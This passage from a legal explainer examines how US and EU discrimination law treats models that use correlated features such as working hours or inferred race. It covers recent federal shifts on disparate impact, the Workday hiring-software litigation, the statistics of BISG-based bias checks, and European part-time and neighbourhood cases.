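| Employment: age | Supreme Court decision of 2005 | Continues, though courts disagree about job applicants |
| Housing, including home loans | Supreme Court decision of 2015 | Continues |
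| Other lending | Agency rules and some lower-court decisions | The CFPB and Justice Department say there is none |
| Programmes with federal funding: race and national origin | Agency rules under Title VI | The Justice Department repealed its rules in December 2025 |

A lender that uses the same hours column for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate impact claim over the mortgages. A claim over the car loans would require a court to reject the government's reading of the credit statute.

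### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Banks and colleagues, he also ordered them to reconsider pending cases and settlements that relied on disparate impact and to explore overriding state protections.

The rules that the Justice Department repealed in December came under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The department reasoned that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination and gives no agency the power to ban unintended effects. Private claimants lost little, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that only agencies could enforce those rules. But that ruling had left people dependent on agencies for protection against unintended effects. Title VI doesn't cover sex, so the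 repeal matters more for a university whose model infers race from addresses than for one whose model infers gender from working hours.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, addressed *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Its central argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers into making decisions based on race. The example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and then lost a discrimination case over that decision, Ricci v. DeStefano (2009).

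The Office concluded that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact is used to detect likely intentional discrimination. It borrowed this approach from *Callais*, the April decision on voting districts, which required a strong inference of intent.

Every step of the claim against the 49-hour rule would become harder:

- The claimant would have to show, from the complaint onwards, that the rule itself caused the gap between women and men.
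- The employer would need only a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose, and its requirements would count as job related unless they were arbitrary. Wanting managers who are available for long hours would probably be enough.
- The claimant would have to prove that judging staff by completed work was equally effective and no more costly. If either point were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

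The Office still allows statistics as evidence of intent, and accepts that refusing an equally good alternative with no drawbacks suggests the employer wanted the effect. An employer that discovered its hours column was predictive only because it revealed gender, and kept it when a better measure was available, could risk liability even under this narrower test.

The Office's reading fits poorly with *Griggs*. There, the Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's high-school diploma and standard intelligence test requirements, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office now lists high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests among the practices that are presumptively job related. It answers that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk that it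 intended to discriminate. That may be a fair account of the company, but the Court wrote that a lack of intent would not save such requirements. The 1991 amendments also require the employer to show business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with presuming it.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, stresses this in *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* and says that employers who follow the opinion do so "at their own risk". The group also objects that *Callais* concerned voting and a different constitutional amendment.

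Banks and colleagues agree that the opinion cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments, but they worry more about what the Supreme Court will do next. In their view, the voting law contained perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to consider racial effects. If the Court was willing to narrow that law, disparate impact provisions in other areas, which have weaker support, may not survive. The Court could strike them down or read them as requiring intent. Either would leave very little law that covers a proxy nobody chose.

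Three days later, the Office answered a question from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against some lenders. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concludes that the Act bans only intentional discrimination, which agrees with the CFPB's April rule.

The argument is about the credit statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers effects when its text refers to the consequences of actions and when that interpretation fits the law's purpose. Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids them to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no similar phrase. It only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" or "because" of certain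 characteristics.

The Office's argument here is stronger than its argument about Title VII, where it has to interpret narrowly a type of claim that Congress expressly adopted. The Supreme Court has never recognised disparate impact under the credit statute. Lower courts that accepted it relied mainly on the statute's legislative history or on earlier interpretations based on that history. In 2018 the Office advised the CFPB that the statute could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. It now explains that courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading, but since 2024 have looked for the best reading.

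The Office of Legal Counsel says in a footnote to its credit opinion that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral characteristic because it believes that characteristic correlates with a protected one. This is broader than the CFPB's exception, which requires an intent to advantage or disadvantage people. But the office also says that the statute applies only when the protected characteristic is "a conscious factor" in the decision. On that reading, Lender B has not violated the statute, because its developers never thought about gender.

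### State laws that name proxies

States have their own discrimination laws, which federal agencies cannot repeal. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026 by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, restates that these states' laws, together with the federal ones, cover practices with "the intent or effect of discrimination". The guidance creates no new rights, but it shows businesses what these officials think they can enforce. Its reference to people's "real or perceived" characteristics could also help the man who works 25 hours and loses points because a model infers he is a woman, since his claim under federal law is uncertain.

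Illinois and California, which both joined the guidance, also have rules that mention proxies. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees on a protected basis. It separately forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The ban on discriminatory effects could apply to a model that uses working hours, but the ban on proxies covers only zip codes. The amendment doesn't specify how an applicant would show that an employer used a zip code as a proxy for race rather than, for instance, to estimate a commute.

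California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. They forbid employers to use automated systems or selection criteria that discriminate on a protected basis, which includes some proxies but not all, and the usual defences remain available. Whether an employer tested its system for bias counts as evidence for or against the employer. Weekly hours would probably not count as "closely" correlated with gender in the general workforce, but a claimant could still argue that a criterion based on hours discriminates, without calling it a proxy.

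Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was broader. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. In 2025, before those duties began, the legislature postponed the law to allow time to change it.

### The lawsuits over hiring software

Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, after applying for about 150 jobs at the company. He alleges that its AI screening tool relied on data correlated with race, such as applicants' schools, work histories and zip codes. He claims both disparate treatment and disparate impact. His complaint alone cannot establish what data the software used or why it ranked him as it did.

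Derek Mobley had made similar claims in 2023 against Workday, which sells recruitment software. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of Mobley's case against Workday to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Workday had argued that Mobley never told it his race or age. His complaint alleged that tools like Workday's can work out race from "zip code, college attended, and membership in certain groups". He had entered a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation date of 1995. Lin found it plausible that the software could perceive from these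 details that he was Black and over 40.

For the purposes of the complaint, that established only what the software could infer. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, and knowing about a harmful effect was not enough to show intent. Mobley may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

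His disparate impact claims survived. Lin thought the number of rejections, their timing and the alleged bias in the training data made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. She also held that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated rejecting or advancing candidates to it.

At the hearing, she had raised the case of a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers don't know what the tool does, so they would lack intent. If the law did not cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

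In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim against Workday. Three more named plaintiffs later joined the case and added claims, including sex discrimination. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she rejected the company's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under that law. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age out of its Title VII opinion, so the opinion does not affect the age claim.

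On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on allegations that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. California's rules may therefore protect applicants in other states when a company runs the software from California.

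Lin also let Jill Hughes continue with a disability claim. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin allowed her to add these allegations but did not decide whether they were true. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), claims covering Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

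Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Looking only at qualifications doesn't rule out proxies, since an applicant's college or employment history can be both a qualification and a clue to race.

The plaintiffs have been unable to obtain the results of those tests. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. If other courts agree, a company that tests its models through its lawyers may be able to learn that a feature is a proxy for race or gender without having to give the evidence to a claimant.

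Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November, which Lin is due to hear on 9 March 2027. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features screened most of them. It argues that each employer decides whether to switch those features on and how to configure them, so there is no single practice to challenge. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that did not.

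If Workday is right about that comparison, the applicants will struggle to show that its software caused their rejections. They also have trouble measuring any disparity by age. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company does not include it.

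## Is it unlawful to infer race or gender only to check for bias?

Inferring race or gender only to check for bias is probably lawful. A lender in the United States can usually estimate its applicants' race or gender to check its model, provided the estimates play no part in decisions about those applicants. The legal risk rises when the lender changes the model because of what the check found. The current federal government regards changing a model to alter the racial balance of its results as discrimination in itself.

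### Asking and guessing

Most discrimination law regulates decisions, but a few rules govern what a company may ask. Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. When people apply for a loan to buy or refinance their home, the lender must ask about race and sex so that regulators can monitor home lending. Credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask, but Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that these companies may invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance.

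To inquire ordinarily means to ask someone, and a lender that looks up a surname in a census table isn't asking anyone. Regulation B even requires some guesses of this kind. If someone applies in person for a home loan and declines to state their race or sex, the lender must record it as far as possible "on the basis of visual observation or surname". It is therefore hard to read the regulation's ban on inquiries as covering every guess from a surname. This requirement applies only to home loans, so it doesn't settle the question for credit cards. But federal regulators have used similar estimates for car loans, which suggests that they saw no conflict there either.

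Buying the information is riskier. The ban on inquiries isn't expressly limited to asking applicants, so a lender that requests their race from a data broker may have made an inquiry, even if the broker only guessed.

According to the CFPB, a lender that asks about marital status, age or income without a permitted reason creates direct evidence that it may have considered a prohibited characteristic. A claimant could argue that race estimates in loan officers' files are the same kind of evidence, so a lender has good reason to let only its compliance team see the estimates.

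Title VII has no general ban on asking about race or sex, so an employer can invite applicants to state both. The Americans with Disabilities Act is stricter. It bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities or giving them a medical examination before making a job offer, and it limits both for existing staff. In Karraker v. Rent-A-Center (2005), a company gave employees who wanted promotion a psychological test with about 500 questions. The company said it used the answers only to measure personality traits. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the test was a medical examination because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness. By that reasoning, an employer that uses a questionnaire to estimate who has a disability could break the law even if no question mentions health. The argument is weaker if the employer instead uses records it already holds, such as an employment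 history with gaps.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids employers to "request, require, or purchase" genetic information, with some exceptions. Under the federal rules, an employer can "request" information without asking a question, for example by searching the internet or listening in on a conversation. But the rules don't count race or ethnicity as genetic information unless it comes from a genetic test, so the law doesn't cover estimating race from a surname.

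### Who uses the estimates

In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally, a car lender, of charging minority borrowers higher interest through the dealers who arranged its loans. Ally's files didn't record race, so the agencies estimated it with BISG, which uses surnames and addresses. Ally agreed to pay $98 million, most of it to borrowers. According to Chen and colleagues, the case was controversial partly because studies had found that BISG appeared to exaggerate disparities.

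Companies also use BISG to check themselves for bias. The law firm Relman Colfax used BISG to test the lending model of Upstart, Sharma's employer, under an agreement with civil rights and borrowers' groups. The firm published its last report in 2024.

When the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, some supporters asked it to confirm that lenders could continue these checks. They pointed out that other federal and state laws still impose liability for effects. The CFPB declined to add anything to the regulation. It said the necessary guidance on its own statute would probably be "too nuanced and detailed", and that it had no authority to advise on other laws.

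Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) says the CFPB signalled that lenders can still do proxy analysis, and advises them to continue. The advice is sensible, but the CFPB's response does not amount to approval. The CFPB also complained in the rule that fear of disparate impact claims compels lenders to consider applicants' protected characteristics. Still, an estimate that affects no decision does not advantage or disadvantage anyone, so the new comment on proxies does not cover it.

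The lender may later have to hand over its results. Regulation B protects some self-tests from disclosure, but only if they create information that the lender could not derive from its loan files. The official commentary excludes statistical analysis of existing files, so a BISG check would probably not qualify. The lender would have to rely on attorney-client privilege, as Workday did.

### How fixed labels distort the gap

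Chen and colleagues show why a bias check can be badly wrong even when the race probabilities are correct. In a version of their example, a lender has 100 white and 100 Black applicants. Seventy white applicants and thirty Black applicants live in a high-income neighbourhood, and the rest live in a low-income one. The compliance team knows where each applicant lives but not their race.

If the team gives everyone a fixed label, it will label all the people in the high-income area white and all the people in the low-income area Black. Alternatively, it can use the probabilities as weights, and count each person in the high-income area as 0.7 of a white applicant and 0.3 of a Black one. The estimated approval rate for a group is then:

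sum of (probability of belonging to the group × decision) ÷ sum of probabilities

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The first two rows below use Chen and colleagues' approval rates. The third applies their formulas to a lender that approves white applicants more often than their Black neighbours. The gaps show how many percentage points higher the approval rate is for white applicants.

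| Approval rates, high-income area | Approval rates, low-income area | True gap | Gap with fixed labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 100%, Black 100% | White 0%, Black 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| White 70%, Black 80% | White 20%, Black 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| White 80%, Black 60% | White 40%, Black 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |

Fixed labels exaggerate the gap because they turn a difference between neighbourhoods into a difference between races. In the first row, the thirty Black applicants the lender approved all count as white.

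Weights give the right answer if race makes no difference to approval among people in the same neighbourhood. Otherwise, the error in a group's approval rate is:

−(average covariance, within neighbourhoods, between belonging to the group and getting approved) ÷ (group's share of applicants)

In the third row, the covariance for white applicants is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 in both neighbourhoods. Half of all applicants are white, so the estimated white approval rate is too low by 0.042 / 0.5 = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The estimated Black rate is 8.4 points too high, so the estimated gap is about 19 points instead of 36. Weights therefore understate the gap by almost half at the one lender that treats Black applicants worse than their white neighbours.

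Chen and colleagues estimated applicants' race for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that also recorded their actual race. They used only the census tract because the public records omit names. Assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their estimated probability of belonging to each group understated them.

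Labelling only the clearest cases made the exaggeration worse. When Chen and colleagues raised the probability threshold from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants they could not label rose from 6.5% to 63%. The Black applicants they could still label lived in heavily Black areas, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than elsewhere.

They also find that weights are accurate if the race probabilities take account of every feature the model uses, because race then cannot make any further difference to the model's output. But the lender would need to know how likely each race is for every combination of those features, and the census tables behind BISG cover only surnames and places.

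Researchers have since proposed two ways to deal with these errors. Kallus, Mao and Angela Zhou developed methods for calculating the full range of gaps that fit the data. In the second row of the table, the two neighbourhoods' approval rates fit any gap from 14 points in favour of Black applicants to 94 points in favour of white applicants. McCartan, Imai and colleagues get a single figure by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. Using North Carolina voter records, they reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is plausible for a model that never receives surnames, but it can fail if a broad group such as Asian Americans contains smaller groups with different surnames and incomes.

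### Ricci v. DeStefano

A lender that finds a gap may want to narrow it, and the leading case on doing so is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven held two exams to choose firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough on either exam for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate impact claim and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

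The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that the city had rejected the exam results because of the successful candidates' race, which was disparate treatment. Avoiding a disparate impact claim could justify this only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose. The difference in pass rates was large enough to start such a claim, but the city lacked strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

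The Court allowed some attention to race. It said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Banks and colleagues point out that *Ricci* might therefore be narrow, since many of New Haven's candidates had spent months preparing and the city announced its decision only after they had taken the exam. By contrast, someone who applies for a loan after the lender has retrained its model has not lost a result they had already earned.

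*Ricci* concerned employment, but if courts applied its test to lending, a car lender would now struggle to pass. If the CFPB and the Office of Legal Counsel are right about the credit statute, the lender faces little federal liability and would have to persuade a court that the risk of a state-law claim was enough to pass. A mortgage lender can still cite the Fair Housing Act as a source of federal liability.

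Chen and colleagues' findings also matter here because a gap calculated from fixed labels may be poor evidence. Suppose the lender in the second row of the table adjusted its approvals until the labelled gap disappeared, but still approved Black applicants ten percentage points more often than their white neighbours. Black applicants' overall approval rate would then be about eight points higher than white applicants', which would give white applicants a good reason to sue.

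### When a correction counts as discrimination

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) support fairness methods but expect courts to treat most of them as affirmative action. They compare separate cut-offs for each race to the University of Michigan's former admissions system, which gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points out of 150. The Supreme Court struck that system down in 2003. In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. For hiring tests covered by the ban, this rules out the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues propose.

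A good motive is unlikely to make an otherwise unlawful bias correction lawful. Ho and Xiang cite the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court rejected Seattle's use of race to decide who could attend oversubscribed schools, even though the city wanted to integrate them. Ho and Xiang focus on government bodies, which the Constitution binds directly, but say much of the law for private companies is similar.

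They think a method that uses race only in training looks legally safer because the finished model appears race-neutral. But they warn that it can still amount to disparate treatment in practice and can produce a worse model. They imagine a technology company that predicts applicants' performance from the number of optional computer science courses they took. Minority students took fewer because they felt unwelcome, so the number is a weak predictor of their performance. A model that ignores race would reject many strong minority candidates. Considering race could make the model both fairer and more accurate.

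Ho and Xiang propose relying on government contracting cases, which allow a public body to use race to remedy its own past discrimination if it has strong evidence of that discrimination and keeps the remedy proportionate. This approach would help only organisations that can show how much of the present gap they caused.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter position in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII. Citing Justice Alito's dissent in the Thomas Jefferson High School case, it says that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. At most, it allows race-based decisions to remedy specific instances of past discrimination. Banks and colleagues, who oppose this approach, warn that under the same reasoning, retraining a hiring model to narrow a racial gap could count as discrimination.

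The Justice Department had taken a different view in 2022, when it settled a housing discrimination suit against Meta. Meta agreed to build a system to make the audience that saw a housing advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it. The system uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of each audience as a whole, and adjusts delivery without giving the advertising model any individual's race.

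In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim argues against Ho and Xiang that a court should ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone before asking whether affirmative action law can justify it. Employers and governments lawfully use racial information in many ways, such as when they collect demographic data or when employers try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Under Title VII, a white applicant must show that the employer took action against her because of her race. An employer that removed an unnecessary obstacle for everyone did not prefer one group over another when it decided about individuals.

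Kim also disputes the idea that the uncorrected model is the true one. Developers choose what to predict, which data to use and how to measure success, and they could often have built another model that was just as accurate but made different predictions about some people. An applicant who would have done better under one of these models was not entitled to have the company use it. Kim says that whether a correction is legal depends on when and how the developers use race.

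### Retraining with inferred race

Suppose a bank uses BISG to estimate the race of its past applicants and finds that its model approves too few Black applicants. It retrains the model to predict repayment while also reducing the racial gap in approvals. The new model receives neither race nor the estimates. It rejects a white applicant whom the old model would have approved.

On Kim's approach, the refused applicant has a weak claim. A Black applicant with the same file would also have been refused, and nobody had promised to assess her with the old model. Her claim is weakest if the two models predict repayment equally well, because then she can't say the bank gave up accuracy to refuse people like her.

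But treating identical files alike does not rule out disparate treatment. An employer that uses working hours to exclude women commits disparate treatment even though it treats identical files alike. The bank changed its model because of the racial result, so her case depends on what the bank was trying to achieve, and retraining can serve two quite different aims.

One aim is to stop the model from using a feature as a stand-in. For example, Lender B could remove working hours from its model once it discovers that they are only a stand-in for gender. Scores would then rise for men and women who work short hours and fall for those who work long hours. Lender B would give up a generalisation about women of the kind that *Manhart* forbids employers to act on, and it is hard to see whom this discriminates against. Kim's argument is convincing here, and even under the June opinion Lender B could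 say that its purpose was to avoid relying on sex, whatever the effect on the gender balance.

The other aim is to keep adjusting the model until the gap closes. In Lipton and colleagues' experiment with simulated job applicants, a method of this kind favored applicants with long hair because women tended to have longer hair. A bank's model might start to reward features only because they are common among Black applicants. Those features would be proxies that the bank's own procedure had selected for their racial effect. The adjusted model would fit the CFPB's comment on proxies better than Lender B's original model does, because the bank intended to advantage a group and Lender B did not. Ho and Xiang's warning applies fully here, and the bank would probably lose before a court that accepted the government's view.

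Using estimated race would not help the defence, since the bank's purpose would still be racial. It would also make the correction less precise. Because BISG relies heavily on neighbourhood to identify Black people, a model trained on its estimates would tend to help people who live in Black neighbourhoods, whatever their race.

A bank that knowingly keeps a stand-in for race or gender in its model also takes a risk, because claimants can use that decision as evidence of intent. The easiest correction to defend is to remove the stand-in before the model goes into use and record the reason.

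## How does European discrimination law treat a correlated feature?

In Europe, using a correlated feature such as working hours usually counts as possible indirect discrimination, which is lawful only if the employer or lender can justify it. A few features are so closely tied to sex or ethnic origin that courts treat their use as direct discrimination, for which there is almost never a defence. Neither kind requires intent, so the reason for choosing a feature, which decides most American cases, matters less than whether its use is direct or indirect discrimination.

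Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably "on grounds of" a protected attribute than a person in a comparable situation. EU law lists a few exceptions, such as casting a woman in a woman's role, but predictive accuracy is not one of them. Weerts and colleagues cite *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled against setting insurance premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims.

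Indirect discrimination involves a neutral rule, which the defendant can justify by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. For sex and ethnic origin, EU directives cover services such as loans as well as jobs. Britain has left the EU, but its Equality Act also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

### Four decades of part-time work

Kingsgate, an English clothing company, paid part-time staff 10% less per hour than full-time staff. All but one of the part-timers were women. The company said the lower rate discouraged absenteeism and kept its expensive machines in use. In Jenkins v Kingsgate (1981), the Court of Justice held that paying part-timers less is sex discrimination only if it is really an indirect way of paying women less. The ruling left unclear whether the employer had to intend that result.

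Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz (1986) removed most of the doubt. Bilka, a German department store, gave part-timers a company pension only if they had worked full time for 15 years out of 20. Karin Weber von Hartz had worked there for 15 years, the last four part time, and got no pension. The Court held that if the rule excluded far more women than men, Bilka had to explain it by factors "unrelated to any discrimination on grounds of sex". Bilka said it wanted fewer part-timers because they tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court left the German judges to decide whether the policy met a real need of the business and was suitable and necessary for meeting it.

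Generalisations about part-timers don't meet this standard. German law once let employers refuse sick pay to people who worked no more than ten hours a week. The government argued that these workers were less integrated into the business, but in Rinner-Kühn (1989) the Court rejected this as a general statement about a category of workers. A lender that assumed part-timers were less reliable borrowers would probably fail the standard too, unless it had evidence.

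### Measuring the disadvantage

EU law has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule of thumb. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British law that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought this gap of 8.5 percentage points looked too small to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for long enough. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted for long enough, but accepted the government's justification. A requirement to work at least 30 hours a week would produce a similar gap between American men and women.

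The Court's 2024 judgment against KfH, a German dialysis provider, started instead from the people the rule disadvantaged. SHRM's *Germany part time workers may claim overtime pay discriminates* describes a claimant who worked 40% of full-time hours. KfH paid a 30% supplement for overtime, but only for hours beyond a full-timer's monthly total. If full time were 160 hours a month, she would be contracted for 64 and could work another 96 without earning the supplement, while a full-time colleague would earn it from the first extra hour.

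Women were also a majority of KfH's full-time staff, so the German Federal Labour Court asked whether the rule could still be indirect sex discrimination. The Court of Justice said it could, provided the people at a disadvantage included considerably more women than men, even if the people who benefited were not mostly men. As DLA Piper's *ECJ ruling on overtime pay of part-time employees* explains, the Court found both less favourable treatment of part-timers and indirect sex discrimination.

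The Court also rejected KfH's two justifications. KfH said the threshold discouraged managers from ordering overtime, but it encouraged them to order extra hours from part-timers, because those hours were cheap. KfH also said it wanted to avoid treating full-timers worse than part-timers. The Court replied that the two groups would be treated alike if all employees earned the supplement once they exceeded their own contracted hours.

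In December 2024, the German court ruled for the claimant. According to the law firm FGvW, more than 90% of the part-time group the court considered were women. The claimant received the extra time credit she had claimed. Mondaq's *Overtime pay for part time workers* reports that she also received €250 in compensation for discrimination.

More than nine in ten part-timers in that group were women. The courts still called the discrimination indirect, and KfH had the chance to justify its rule. That makes it hard to argue that a strong correlation is enough for direct discrimination.

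A claimant doesn't always need figures from the employer. Kliemt.blog (2020) discusses the case of an Austrian university researcher who argued that rules on fixed-term contracts disadvantaged part-timers, and therefore women. The Court said this could be indirect discrimination if the rules affected significantly more women than men and had no objective justification. It also let her rely on general labour-market statistics if she could not easily obtain more specific data. An applicant who challenges a lender's use of working hours could also begin with national figures.

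### Features that courts treat as the attribute

Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job at a Dutch training centre and told the selection committee she was pregnant. The committee considered her the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not cover her maternity benefits. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing someone a job because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. Neither the absence of male candidates nor the cost of hiring Dekker changed the result.

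In James v Eastleigh (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James went swimming at 61, he paid and she did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords still found direct discrimination, by three votes to two, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

Weerts and colleagues explain that British judges have since required an "exact correspondence". Everyone a challenged rule harms must belong to the group, though the rule need not harm every member. The swimming-pool rule met this test because everyone it harmed was a man, even though it harmed only men aged 60 to 64.

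Excluding part-time workers can even be direct sex discrimination. In *Nikoloudi* (2005), the Greek telephone company OTE kept part-time cleaners out of permanent posts, and its staff regulations allowed only women to be part-time cleaners. The Court of Justice held that excluding them was direct discrimination. At KfH, by contrast, a part-timer was very likely, but not certain, to be a woman.

The EU test may be slightly looser than the British one. Weerts and colleagues cite *WABE* (2021), in which employers restricted religious, political and philosophical symbols at work. The Court held that banning all visible symbols was not direct discrimination, but that banning only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so it did not correspond exactly to religion.

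### Birthplaces and neighbourhoods

Ethnic origin is harder to tie to a single feature. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company asked Ismar Huskic for extra identification because his driving licence showed he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. He was a Danish citizen, and the company did not ask his Danish-born partner for any. The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, and that country of birth alone is not enough to presume a person's ethnic group.

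Two years earlier, in *CHEZ* (2015), the Court had been much stricter when the correlated feature was a neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters about six metres up, out of customers' reach, in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district, complained although she was not Roma.

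The Court said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian authorities but listed evidence that suggested direct discrimination, including the company's claims that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering.

The cases are consistent if direct discrimination can arise in two ways. *Dekker* and *James* depended on how closely the feature matched the attribute. In *CHEZ* the match was imperfect, as Nikolova's own case showed, so the outcome depended on why the company singled out the district. This focus on the reason resembles the American approach, but the reason can be a stereotype that a company applies without wishing to harm anyone.

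In December 2025, the Court decided *Slagelse*, another case about neighbourhoods. Danish law requires plans to reduce public family housing in certain disadvantaged areas where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. Similar areas below that threshold do not face the same requirement. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged lease terminations under these plans.

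According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on the judgment, Danish judges must examine whether the criterion is truly based on the ethnic origin of most residents. Nationality or country of birth is not enough on its own to show this. But a criterion that covers many ethnic origins can still be "directly or inseparably linked" to ethnic origin, and lawmakers' preparatory documents may help show that link. A higher risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment.

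If the judges find no direct discrimination, they must consider whether the law puts people from certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. The disadvantage need not fall on only one group. The judges must then decide whether the law pursues social cohesion consistently and proportionately, given that it leaves out comparable areas with fewer non-Western residents.

The Danish Supreme Court ruled much more favourably on the law on 23 November 2026, in a separate case from Helsingør, where a housing association had ended 91 leases to keep a neighbourhood from falling into the strictest category. The court's summary, Højesteret's *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), says that using the criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, adds that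 the judges considered the criterion neutral and found no evidence that particular ethnic groups were at a disadvantage.

This is hard to reconcile with *Slagelse*, where the Court of Justice said that a disadvantage can fall on several ethnic groups at once. It also shows how much freedom national courts have in applying a test that the Court has explained. A company that used "born outside the West" as a feature in a model might win a discrimination case in Denmark but lose the same case elsewhere.

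### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

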